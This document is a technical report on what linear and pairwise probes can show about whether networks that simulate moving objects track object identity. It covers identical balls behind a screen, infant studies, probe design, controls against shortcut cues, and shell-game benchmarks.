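# Linear Probes and Object Identity: What They Can and Cannot Show About a Network That Simulates Moving Objects

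## Objects, simulations and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to read out some property of the network's input. The technique developed around image classifiers and language models, but it applies just as well to networks that predict how a scene of moving objects will change. One property worth reading out of such a network is object identity, or whether an object at one time is the same individual as an object at another.

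Two identical balls roll towards each other along a table, one from the left and one from the right, and disappear behind a screen in the middle. A moment later, a ball rolls out on each side. If the balls run in separate lanes, they have passed each other, and the ball on the right is the one that went in on the left. If they share a lane, they have collided and each has rolled back the way it came. A camera level with the table records almost the same film in both cases, because identical balls that collide head-on without losing energy swap velocities. Either way, a ball leaves on the right at nearly the same moment and speed. The frames after the balls come out do not show which ball is which. Earlier footage might, for instance if it shows the balls rolling past each other in the open, which would reveal that there are two lanes.

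A network can predict the next second of this film well whether or not it distinguishes the balls, because the next second looks the same whichever ball is which. Its output is therefore poor evidence of whether it distinguishes them, and the natural next step is to look inside the network.

### What a network that simulates a scene computes

A network that simulates moving objects takes in a scene one step at a time. Each step may be a video frame, or a few words or numbers that describe where things are. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one image patch, time step or token (a unit of a sequence, such as a word or part of a word). The last layers turn activations into a prediction of what comes next. Sometimes that prediction becomes the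 next input, and the network continues without new observations. Dynamic simulation is the network's step-by-step prediction of how a scene changes, with or without new observations.

The relevant networks are video predictors and sequence models. A video predictor takes frames as input. It often has an encoder, which turns the visible frames into activations, and a predictor, which fills in or forecasts what is not visible. A sequence model takes a string of tokens, which might describe the moves of the two balls one after another, and predicts the next token.

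Whether a network can track object identity depends largely on how it uses information from earlier frames. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, contrast feedforward and recurrent networks. A feedforward image network analyses each frame separately, so its earlier computations can't affect its current ones. Given a frame with a white ball on the right, it produces the same activations whichever ball that is, so no probe on those activations could identify the ball. A recurrent network updates an internal state at every step, and that state can in principle record which ball went where. Many current sequence models and video predictors instead process a long stretch of steps together and let later steps draw directly on earlier ones. Both recurrent networks and these models could therefore distinguish the balls, but whether a particular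 trained network does so has to be tested.

### What a linear probe is

To train a probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many examples, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each with the correct answer about the property of interest. The probe, a much simpler model, then learns to predict that answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For the two balls, the labels might be "same ball" and "other ball", which the researcher can look up because the program that generated the clip recorded both paths.

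The name and basic idea of linear probes come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without disturbing it. In one experiment, they placed probes along ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, and used each one to classify images. The error rate on the validation images fell from 94 percent for the probe after the first block of layers to 31 percent for the probe after the sixteenth.

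Alain and Bengio explain that improvement by distinguishing how much information a layer holds from how convenient its form is. Deeper layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so they cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself does, but they can put it in a more convenient form. The pixels already determine whether there is a lion in the picture, but no weighted sum of pixels will find it. By the last layers, the network has rearranged the same information so that a weighted sum is enough. A linear probe measures whether the activations contain a property in a form simple enough for a linear readout.

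Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns. It fits its own weights to labelled examples, so some of its success may come from the probe rather than the network. Language researchers had begun similar work slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such studies built up a rich catalogue of the information present in networks' activations between 2016 and 2019. The survey also cautions that it takes care to work out what can be concluded from the presence of information.

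### Which one, as opposed to what, where and whether

The two balls are the same in the sense that they look alike, but they are not the same object. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, call these two senses of "the same" featural and numerical identity. They illustrate the difference with cans of Coke at a gathering. The cans all look alike, so to know which is yours you have to have followed where it went. Object identity here always means numerical identity. A probe that reads colour, size or shape from an activation is reading appearance, which doesn't help distinguish balls that look alike.

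Appearance can also change while the individual stays the same. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe the "tunnel effect", in which an object passes behind something and comes out a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing, and people may still see a single object.

An object's category is distinct from its identity. A network may classify both balls perfectly as balls without representing which is which. But identity still depends on category, because whether something is the same depends on what kind of thing is meant. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, give the example of a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly, which is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar. For the balls, the relevant kind is "physical object", and its criteria for identity concern space and time. One object cannot be in two places at once, two objects cannot fill the same place,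 and an object moves from one place to another along a connected path.

Position is the property most easily mistaken for identity, since at any one instant it is the only thing that separates two identical balls at rest. In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten identical white crosses. Between one and five flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random. After some seconds a small square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key if that cross was a target, all without moving their eyes. With five targets they were still right 85.6 percent of the time. Because only a cross's history, and not its position or appearance at the moment of the test, marked it as a target, anyone who succeeded must somehow have followed the targets through time.

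One way to track targets is to keep a table of their positions and update it by visiting each target in turn. Pylyshyn and Storm estimated that a viewer who did this would score no more than about 40 percent in a second version of the task. Their subjects scored 87 percent, which they took as evidence that people track several objects in parallel. A network could still use the strategy, carrying an entry for "the ball that started on the left" and updating its coordinates at every step. At any single moment, that entry holds only a position. It becomes a record of identity through the link from one moment's entry to the next, and a probe that correctly reports a ball on the left of the frame has not tested that link.

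People may track objects successfully without knowing which is which. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, Pylyshyn (2004) gave each target its own number or starting place, and people who tracked the targets well were poor at recalling which was which. They tended to mix up objects that came close together, and mixed up two targets more often than a target and a non-target. Similarly, a viewer may be sure that both balls on the table are the original ones but have lost track of which came from the left. A network could also track targets without keeping their identities distinct, and a probe that only had to tell targets from non-targets would miss this.

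Psychologists call the sort of record that would close the gap an "object file". In 1992 Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed that vision opens a file for each thing it picks out, keeps the file attached by following the thing's path, and records the thing's colour, shape and other features in it. Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, describe the task that goes with the theory. Two letters appear inside two frames and vanish, the empty frames move, and then a single letter appears in one of them. People are quicker to confirm that they have seen the letter before if it appears in its original frame. The letter and its place on the display can be the same in both cases, so the difference in speed depends on which frame the letter belonged to.

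In this literature, "identity" sometimes means nearly the opposite of what it means in this report. In the best-known example from Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, a crowd shouts "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman!" about a single object. The three researchers would say that the object's identity changes while the object remains. In this report's terms, its identity stays the same and only its apparent category changes.

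Work with infants shows that the two main sources of evidence about identity, an object's path and its features, can be separated within one mind. Adults use both, along with knowledge of kinds, but path seems to dominate (Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy, 2013). In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995), 4-month-olds watched a cylinder go behind one narrow screen and a matching cylinder come out from behind another, with nothing crossing the gap between the screens. An adult would infer that there were two cylinders. The screens were then removed to show either one cylinder or two, and the infants' looking times were consistent with the same inference.

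Xu and Carey tested the same idea with 10-month-olds and then removed the path evidence. In their first experiment, after a display in which nothing had crossed the gap, the babies looked longer at a single toy (9.3 seconds on average) than at two (7.5 seconds). Without such a display, they showed no preference for one toy. In the second experiment, a duck came out on one side of a single wide screen and a foam ball on the other, never both together. The babies showed the same pattern of looking as babies who had seen no toys come out, so the difference between a duck and a ball did not lead them to expect two objects. They did expect two if they had briefly seen both toys together before the display began, and by 12 months infants expected two even without that view. A network might equally well rely on features alone or on paths alone. Two identical balls are a stringent example because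 only their paths can distinguish them.

These studies also show that a negative result can depend on the task. Spelke and colleagues found no sign that 4-month-olds use an object's speed to decide whether one object or two had been behind a screen. In *Infants' use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events*, Wilcox and Schweinle (2003) got the same negative result at that age with their own procedure, but then found with a more sensitive task that young infants do use speed.

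Permanence is the continued existence of an object that nobody can see. A viewer may be certain that two balls are still behind a screen without knowing which will come out where. Meltzoff and Moore argue that an infant may also take a ball for the same one it saw earlier without having represented it while it was hidden. An infant who looks to the far edge of the screen before the ball arrives may simply be extending the path it saw, and may identify the ball that appears as the same one because it lies on that path. Many developmental psychologists disagree, and take the same looks as evidence that the infant believes the hidden ball still exists. Whichever account of infants is right, a network's correct forecast of when and where a ball will reappear does not establish that anything inside the network represented the ball while it was out of sight.

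### Three things "the network represents identity" can mean

The weakest claim is that identity is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe, here a linear one, can predict from the activations which ball is which, with better than chance accuracy on clips it was not trained on. This claim is about what information the activations contain and in what form. A probe score tests it directly, provided the researcher has ruled out that the probe did the tracking itself.

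A stronger claim is that the network keeps track of each ball's identity while the balls are hidden. A good probe score on frames after the balls reappear does not establish this, because a network with access to the whole clip could work out the identities at that point from the earlier frames. Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from activations the network computed while the balls were hidden, so a probe can contribute only if the researcher applies it to those activations.

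The strongest claim is that the network uses identity, meaning that its predictions depend on it. Suppose that two balls look alike, but an earlier collision with a wall showed that one is hollow, and that a third ball is at rest on the right. The third ball's speed after a collision depends on which of the two hits it. If the network uses identity, swapping its internal codes for the two balls should change a prediction of a hard hit into one of a soft hit, and vice versa. No probe score, however high, can replace this test. Belinkov explains that researchers train the network on one task and the probe on another, so the probe's success does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. He cites experiments in which probes recovered a property from networks whose training task did not require it.

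The claims increase in strength, but a stronger one can be true when a weaker one is false. A network could make every prediction about the hollow ball correctly and still store which ball it is in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. A linear probe would then score at chance even though the network uses the ball's identity all the time.

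## Turning object identity into a target for a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs a correct answer for every example. For object identity, the answer can be a label on a single activation, such as "this is ball A", or a relation between two activations from different moments, such as "this is the ball seen earlier". Correct labels at both moments determine whether the relation holds, but a linear probe may predict one of these targets perfectly and fail completely at the other on the same network.

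Two identical balls can't be told apart by appearance, so labeling them requires a convention. We call the ball that came in from the left A and the other B. A label probe takes the activation for one ball after it emerges from behind the screen and classifies it as "A" or "B". A relation probe takes that activation and one for a ball before it reaches the screen, and classifies the two balls as "same" or "different".

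### Why a weighted sum misses the relation

Suppose a network's activation is always +v for ball A and always −v for ball B, where v is a vector of length 1. (Real activations also hold other information, which doesn't matter here.) A probe with weights v can then easily distinguish the balls. It computes v·x by multiplying v and the activation x number by number and adding up the results, which gives +1 for ball A and −1 for ball B.

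For the relation, we call the earlier activation x and the later one y, and we assume that the four possible pairs (x, y) are equally frequent.

| Earlier activation x | Later activation y | Correct answer | v·x + v·y − 1 | x·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +v | +v | same | +1 | +1 |
| −v | −v | same | −3 | +1 |
| +v | −v | different | −1 | −1 |
| −v | +v | different | −1 | −1 |

The obvious way to give a linear probe two activations, x and y, is to concatenate them. The probe's score is then w·x + u·y + b, where w and u are the weights for the two activations and b is a constant. The two "same" inputs, (+v, +v) and (−v, −v), average to zero, and so do the two "different" inputs.

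Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe with two possible answers, fails for this reason. It converts the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the correct answers as probable as possible. At zero weights, every pair gets a probability of one half, and the direction of the update depends only on the difference between the two class averages. Here the averages are equal, so the loss that training minimises is flat at zero weights. Because this loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, no other weights can give a lower loss. Training therefore ends with zero weights and 50 percent accuracy.

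Weights chosen by hand could do a little better. The fourth column of the table shows a linear score that is positive for one "same" pair and negative for the other three pairs, so a threshold at zero classifies three of the four pairs correctly. No linear score can classify all four correctly. The scores of the two "same" pairs always add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two "different" pairs, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

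The product x·y, in the last column, is right every time. A pairwise probe generalises it to xᵀWy + b, where W is a grid with one weight for every combination of a number in x and a number in y. For the two balls, W only has to pick out the direction v in both activations. The readout is still simple in the sense that, for any fixed x, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in y, with weights that x determines. But if activations have 1,000 numbers each, a linear probe on one activation has 1,000 weights and an unrestricted pairwise probe has a million, which gives it much more capacity to memorise its training examples.

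A researcher who trained only the side-by-side probe would thus report a score at chance for a network that marks every ball perfectly.

### Pairwise probes on still images

The contrast between linear and pairwise readouts also appears in real networks. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. It passes information between patches through attention, which compares patches by multiplying their activations. Li and colleagues therefore reasoned that if such a network represents which patches belong together, a probe that multiplies two patches' activations may well be able to read that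 information.

They compared several probes on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects. In the formulas below, x and y are the activations of two patches at the same layer, σ turns a score into a probability, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

| Probe | Formula | How it compares the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(Wx + Wy + b) | Adds a weighted sum for each patch |
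| Diagonal quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b), with W diagonal | Multiplies each number in x only by its counterpart in y |
| Low-rank quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b) | Reduces each patch to a few numbers, then multiplies those |
| Pointwise | pᵀq, where p = softmax(Wx + b) and q = softmax(Wy + b) | Labels each patch separately, then computes the chance that the labels agree |

In the low-rank probe, W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so swapping the two patches does not change the score. The pointwise probe is in effect a label probe used to predict a relation between the two patches. One version used object classes as labels, and the other used individual objects.

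In DINOv2-Large, a network that learned from images without labels, the full quadratic probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. Its accuracy peaked at 90.2 percent, about three-quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 percent, since most pairs of patches come from different objects. A fairer baseline, a single threshold on the distance between the two patches' activations, scored 77.2 percent.

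The result also depended on how a network was trained, so the architecture alone does not produce the signal. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, reached 82.9 percent. MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches, reached 76.3 percent, below the distance threshold. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) tested MAE again with equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs. The probe ranked a "same" pair above a "different" one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

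(The word "linear" needs some care in this literature. One of Singal's probes takes a weighted sum of the products of matching numbers in x and y, and Singal calls it linear. Li and colleagues would call the same formula diagonal quadratic. It can solve some versions of the four-pair problem, whereas their own linear probe can't.)

High accuracy on photographs might still come from distinguishing categories, such as cars and boats, rather than individual objects. To test this, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe's scores grouped patches with similar surfaces. By the middle layers, they grouped patches by individual car, but in later layers they increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, the scores for pairs of patches with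 one on each car clustered near 0 before layer 12, but had a strong peak at 1 by the final layer. Someone who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network never distinguished the two cars.

Singal found the same weakness on a larger scale. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and the gap remained after matching the pairs for distance and object size. The probe also became less likely to link two patches of one object as the distance between them grew. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the average probability of "same" for patches of a large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. Singal notes that some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations anyway. But the decline means a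 good average score may come largely from pairs that are close together. Two identical balls that have just rolled out on opposite sides of a screen are a hard case for both reasons, since they have the same class and every useful comparison spans a long distance.

Information about position helps a network separate identical objects in a single image. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical contents, attention can treat them differently only by using information about their positions. They also found that a linear probe became much worse at reading a patch's position at layer 21, late in the network, and they suggest that this loss explains why the two cars merge. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) provide further evidence that location matters. They trained quadratic probes on images of two identical blobs, where always giving the more common answer would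 score 50.1 percent. Accuracy usually dropped when they broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling them within each blob, so the probes had been using information about continuous contours. But accuracy on the scrambled blobs remained far above 50.1 percent, which Tartaglini and Lepori attribute to other cues such as proximity.

All of these experiments used still images. IsSameObject compares two places at one moment, when position alone is enough to tell two cars apart. A probe for identity over time has to compare two moments, and the balls may have changed places between them. The probe can keep the same form, with x and y taken from different times.

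Some evidence suggests that pairwise comparison works on moving scenes too. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) describes a method that uses activations from a video generator to carry object outlines forward from frame to frame. The activations reflect motion as well as appearance, and the method could follow objects that looked alike. This supports using pairwise comparison for objects in view, but it doesn't show whether the comparison works when an object is behind a screen and its motion can't be seen.

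### Tags that change from clip to clip

The four-pair example assumed that ball A's code is +v in every clip, but a network has no particular reason to keep the code the same across clips. It might give +v to whichever ball it processes first and −v to the other, and keep those codes fixed until the clip ends. Suppose that the ball from the left gets +v in half of the clips and −v in the rest. The codes distinguish the balls perfectly within each clip, but each ball's average activation across clips is zero. Logistic regression then fails for the same reason as before, and the label probe scores at chance. The product x·y avoids this problem because it is +1 for two activations of the same ball whichever code the ball received, since flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged.

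If a label probe performs at chance, the reason may be only that the researcher's labels follow a different convention from the network's tags. For example, if the network tags objects by order of appearance, the label "entered first" would work and "came from the left" would fail. Trying several conventions is worthwhile, but a relation probe avoids having to guess the convention.

Engineers who build object trackers have met the same difficulty. Gao, Qi and Wang (2025) point out in *Multiple Object Tracking as ID Prediction* that the identity numbers in tracking datasets only show which detections are the same object. If a dataset numbers four dancers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a tracker that calls them 8, 5, 7 and 3 is equally correct, as long as it uses those numbers consistently. A classifier with a fixed label for each person also has no label for someone new. Their tracker instead gives each path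 so far a random number and learns to predict which of those numbers each object in the next frame should have.

They compared this approach with two others on the same frozen activations from an object detector, using videos of group dances. A method that trained on fixed identity labels and then matched people by similarity scored 11.5 for association accuracy, which measures how well a tracker keeps each person's detections together over time. A method that learned directly from matching and non-matching pairs scored 22.6, and predicting the number from each person's history scored 41.1. How identity is turned into a training task evidently matters a lot. But the prediction method reads the activations with a multi-layer transformer that has access to many past frames, so part of its advantage comes from tracking done by the transformer itself, and a probe that powerful would provide little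 evidence about the detector.

Tags can also change within a clip. Some video models represent a scene as a set of "slots", vectors that each come to stand for one object. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a model run on each frame separately with one that passes its slots from each frame to the next. They scored how well the slots divided the image into the true objects, with 100 as perfect and 0 as chance. The two models scored 41.7 and 41.9 on single frames, but over whole videos the separate-frame model dropped to 12.1 and the slot-passing model to 32.1. The separate-frame model had found the objects about as well, but an object in slot 2 in one frame might be in slot 5 in the next.

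A label probe tied to slot numbers would fail on that model. The paper addresses this by matching each frame's slots to the most similar slots in the previous frame, which kept objects' identities stable without a learned model of how they move. This works when the activations distinguish the objects. If two balls are identical, matching can use little except their positions, which don't help if both balls have been out of sight.

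Tags based on position occur in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that one such model, Qwen2-VL, identifies objects internally by codes for their positions, much as language models link names to attributes through codes with no content of their own. When they swapped the codes of two objects in the layers that look up an object's features, the model reported the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93 to 99 percent. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found related codes in 11 models. They placed many different objects at each position in a four-by-four grid and averaged the activations for the objects' names, so that the averages differed mostly in position. These codes are added to the activation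 of the word for the object. They also found similar codes for time in models that take video.

A position tag such as "left" identifies a ball throughout a clip if the network sets the tag when the ball enters and keeps it attached to that ball. If the network updates the tag in every frame, "left" only marks whichever ball is on the left at that moment. Both methods give the same tags until the balls change sides. After that, a relation probe that reads updated tags will wrongly match the ball that went in on the left with the ball that came out on the left.

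### When predicting the next frame requires identity

So far we have assumed that the network represents object identity, but the example of the two balls shows why a network trained to predict frames may not need to.

Suppose two balls of equal mass, moving along the same line with velocities a and b, collide head-on without losing any energy. Momentum is conserved, so the new velocities a′ and b′ satisfy a′ + b′ = a + b. Kinetic energy is also conserved, so a′² + b′² = a² + b². These equations have exactly two solutions. Either each ball keeps its velocity, as it would if they missed each other, or they exchange velocities, as they do when they collide. The conservation laws therefore determine the two final velocities, but not which ball has which.

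Because the balls look alike, a predictor that keeps only an unordered list of positions and velocities can forecast both films as accurately as one that also records which ball is which. Training therefore does not reward keeping that extra record.

For real balls the match is not quite exact, because they bounce when their surfaces touch, while their centres are still one diameter apart. The ball that leaves on the right after a collision is therefore one diameter ahead of where a ball that passed through would be. For balls 4 centimetres across, moving at 1 metre per second, that is a lead of 0.04 seconds, or one frame of a film at 25 frames per second. A precise enough predictor could use this lead to tell collisions from passes, unless whoever makes the clips removes it.

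The example qualifies an argument about video models. *The generator is the tracker* (2026) argues that, to make a coherent video, a generator must work out which pixels belong to the same object across frames, even when something hides the object. This is plausible for most footage. If a dancer in a red shirt passes behind a pillar, the shirt must still be red when the dancer reappears, so the generator must keep some information about that dancer while they are hidden. But it only needs to keep information that affects how later frames look. If two dancers looked exactly alike, the generator could mix them up and the video would be just as coherent. In the paper's demonstration, a generator paints each dancer in a constant colour, but it had been trained further on 40 videos with the identities marked, so some of the ability may have come from that training.

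Identity matters for prediction when something hidden or later depends on it. Suppose the ball from the left contains a lamp that flashes every ten seconds, and the earlier footage shows a flash and the lanes. The balls still weigh the same, so the film of the crossing is unchanged, but the model now has to predict which side the next flash will appear on. If it has lost track of the balls and training penalises squared error, its best forecast is a half-bright flash on both. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared error is 0.25 for each ball, or 0.5 in total, while a model that has kept track has no error.

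Giving the balls different hidden masses would also make identity matter, but balls of unequal mass do not exchange velocities when they collide, so a film of a collision would no longer look like a film of a pass. For example, if a solid ball meets a hollow one of half its mass at equal speed, the solid ball rolls back at a third of that speed and the hollow one at five-thirds of it. A difference in mass therefore works only in clips where the two balls pass without touching.

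Shell games use the same principle with a hidden object. The cups look alike, but only one has a ball under it, so what a frame shows when someone lifts a cup depends on which cup it is. According to *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026), open video-language models from eight families answered between 22 and 40 percent of one benchmark's shell games correctly, where guessing would give 33 percent. Because those scores measure only the models' answers, they don't show whether activations somewhere inside the models track the right cup.

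Even when identity matters, training may only weakly favor representing it. A lamp that flashes for one frame every ten seconds affects one frame in 250, so losing track of the balls adds an average of 0.002 to the error per frame, and a network may reduce its error more by drawing the shadows better. However, training on varied footage might teach a network to follow objects because most objects look different from one another, and the network might then follow identical balls as well, even though this does not reduce its error.

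## Building clips in which only the past tells the objects apart

A probe can score well on identity by reading something that correlates with it, such as position, time within the clip, appearance or the order in which a program lists the objects. Whoever generates the clips can remove all four correlations before training a probe.

### What can stand in for identity

Suppose the two balls collide and keep their sides in 90 percent of the clips, and pass each other in the rest. A probe that reads only which side a ball is on, and labels every ball on the left "A", scores 90 percent, because it is wrong only when the balls pass. If half of the clips show passes, the same probe scores 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

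Even with balanced clips, frames from before the balls pass behind the screen can raise the score, because ball A is always on the left in those frames. If they make up half of the data, a probe that reads only the side scores 100 percent on them and 50 percent on the rest, or 75 percent overall. A score for identity should therefore leave them out.

A probe can also tell the balls apart by combining position with time. Video networks usually add a code for the time step to their activations, so a probe can often read how far into the clip a frame is. If the balls changed sides at frame 50 of every clip, side and time together would identify each ball in every frame. To prevent this, half of the clips should show no change of sides, and the balls should meet at the same range of times in both kinds of clip. In longer clips, the number of passes has to vary too, because balls that pass each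 other five times in every clip always finish on the opposite side from where they started.

In generated clips, both balls can easily be given the same shape, size and texture. Making them look identical is much harder in real footage, where a network could recognise a ball by a scratch or a slightly different shade without following it.

If the network receives a description of the scene instead of pixels, and the description gives ball A's coordinates first at every step, the network can identify each ball by its place in the list. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, guarded against this in a benchmark of physically possible and impossible events. Their test clips come with an outline of each object in each frame, and the researchers shuffle the outlines randomly from frame to frame. If something hides the middle of an object, the two visible pieces get separate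 outlines. The researchers consider linking the outlines over time part of the problem a system has to solve. For the two balls, a coin flip at every step could decide which one the description lists first.

### A rule for single frames

These remedies all aim to make the label statistically independent of the current frame, so that seeing the frame doesn't make either answer more likely. No readout of that frame alone can then beat chance. Write X for the frame, L for the label and f for any readout, and let the two labels be equally common. Then

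P(f(X) = L) = Σₓ P(X = x) · P(L = f(x) | X = x) = Σₓ P(X = x) · ½ = ½.

The rule holds however powerful f is. If one label is more common, no readout can do better than to give that label every time.

The label has to be independent of the whole frame, so balancing each cue separately is not enough. Suppose fast balls always pass and slow balls always collide, and each kind makes up half of the clips. Guessing from side alone or speed alone is then right 50 percent of the time, but the two together identify every ball.

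Many video networks process a whole clip together, so an activation for one frame can contain information from later frames. The label therefore has to be independent of everything visible from when the balls come out until the end of the clip the network receives. One small cue is that balls that collide come out one diameter ahead of balls that pass each other. The generator can remove this cue by moving passing balls forward one diameter while they are behind the screen.

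### The No-False-Positives test

Motion and position raise a similar problem, which Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) call the coupling problem and solve with a proof in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*. A ball that moves left also changes position, so a direction in a network's activations that seems to encode leftward motion may only encode "ball at this position". A linear probe that reads speed accurately doesn't resolve the problem, because the probe may be combining several such position signals.

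Their clips show one white ball on a plain grey background, so the ball's position determines the whole frame. They call a direction static if its activation at the ball's patch depends only on the ball's current position. They test for directions that are not static, and the clips must meet two main conditions.

The starting position must be uniformly random and independent of how the ball moves. It must also come from a range wide enough that, in every frame, the ball could be anywhere on the screen (the coverage condition). For example, if the screen runs from 0 to 10 and the ball never moves more than 6 from its start, the starting positions have to run from −6 to 16. In each frame, the ball then has a 10 in 22 chance of being on the screen and is equally likely to be at any point there. Some clips never show the ball, but they have to stay in the set. The test counts the activation as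 zero whenever the ball is off the screen.

For each clip, the test computes the covariance between the activation and some property of the motion, such as speed. If aₜ is the activation in frame t, mₜ is the property, T is the number of frames, and ā and m̄ are averages over the clip, the covariance is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(mₜ − m̄).

For a static direction, C averages zero over many clips. The proof has four steps:

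1. The deviations mₜ − m̄ add up to zero, so the term with ā drops out and C = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ(mₜ − m̄).
2. Keep the motion fixed and average over starting positions. The motion doesn't depend on the start, so the average of C is (1/T) Σₜ E[aₜ](mₜ − m̄).
3. A static direction responds only to position, and the coverage condition gives positions on the screen the same distribution in every frame. E[aₜ] is therefore the same number, μ, in every frame.
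4. The average of C is then (μ/T) Σₜ (mₜ − m̄), which is zero.

If the average covariance differs reliably from zero, the direction cannot be static. The average correlation coefficient would not work as a test, because correlation divides each clip's covariance by a quantity that depends on where the ball was. In a counterexample from the paper, a static direction has covariances of +1, −½ and −½ in three equally likely cases, which average zero, but the correlations are +1, −1 and −1, which average −⅓.

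Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich applied the test to 3,000 clips and five properties: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, size of acceleration and direction of motion. They tested each number in the final layer's activations as a separate direction. The test flagged 70 percent of these directions in VideoMAE, a network that learned to fill in missing parts of videos, and 29 percent in V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict activations for missing parts. It flagged none of the 768 directions in their negative control, the image network DINOv2, which can't encode motion across frames.

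Those percentages don't measure how much of a network is devoted to motion, because the test can flag directions with very little motion content. On artificial activations with a known composition, it flagged every direction whose motion content was as little as 0.0063 percent of its squared length. The guarantee applies to averages over unlimited clips. With a finite set, the significance threshold allows up to a 5 percent chance, for each property, of flagging at least one static direction.

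The test has other limits, according to the paper. A direction it flags may encode a different property that varies with the chosen one. The test can also miss a direction that encodes motion in a way that doesn't vary with the chosen property, and it can find only the kinds of change that the clips contain.

For the two balls, a more serious limit is that a direction can pass the test by recording motion rather than identity. A direction that records the speed of whichever ball is in view would pass, but it can't tell the balls apart because both come out at the same speed. The balls also violate the proof's condition that two objects have independent starting positions. Without that condition, the distance between the objects may change in a regular way during the clip, as it does when balls always roll towards each other and then apart. A direction that responds when two balls are close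 together could then be flagged even though a single frame is enough to compute it.

The approach carries over if we compare clips instead of frames. We choose one moment after the balls come out and compare the clips where ball A is on the right with those where ball B is. If the frames at that moment have the same distribution in both groups, any direction that depends only on the frame has the same average in both, so its covariance with the label is zero. Any reliable difference between the groups must therefore come from earlier in the clip.

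### Shortcuts in a shell-game benchmark

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) found such shortcuts in the Perception Test, an older benchmark that includes real recordings of people shuffling cups over a hidden object. In some clips the cups looked different from one another, so a model could find the right cup by its appearance. Some cups were transparent, and two clips ended with the cups lifted, which showed the answer.

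Liu and Lee removed the cup-game clips with visual shortcuts or no swaps from the test set, leaving 107 of 189. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80 percent on the full 189 and 36 percent on the remaining 107. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31 percent, where guessing would give 33 percent. Most of its original score evidently came from clips that didn't require it to follow a cup through a shuffle.

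The replacement, VET-Bench, consists of 100 generated clips. Half show a ball under one of three identical opaque cups, and half show a queen among three playing cards that turn face down. Each clip has five two-second swaps. No single frame after the opening reveals where the target is, and no arrows or other marks show which objects are changing places.

To make sure the clips have a definite answer, Liu and Lee require 2d < Δ, where d is the farthest any object moves between consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. An object's next position is then the only one within d of its last position, because two such positions would be at most 2d apart, and objects are never that close. If cups never come closer than 10 centimetres to each other, any movement of less than 5 centimetres per frame meets this condition. The two balls violate it when they meet behind the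 screen, so their clips need the earlier footage of the lanes.

Every model that Liu and Lee tested without extra training scored close to chance on VET-Bench, including Gemini-3-Pro at 34 percent. Most were nearly perfect when the cups didn't move, but accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. With only two cups, the models still did no better than guessing.

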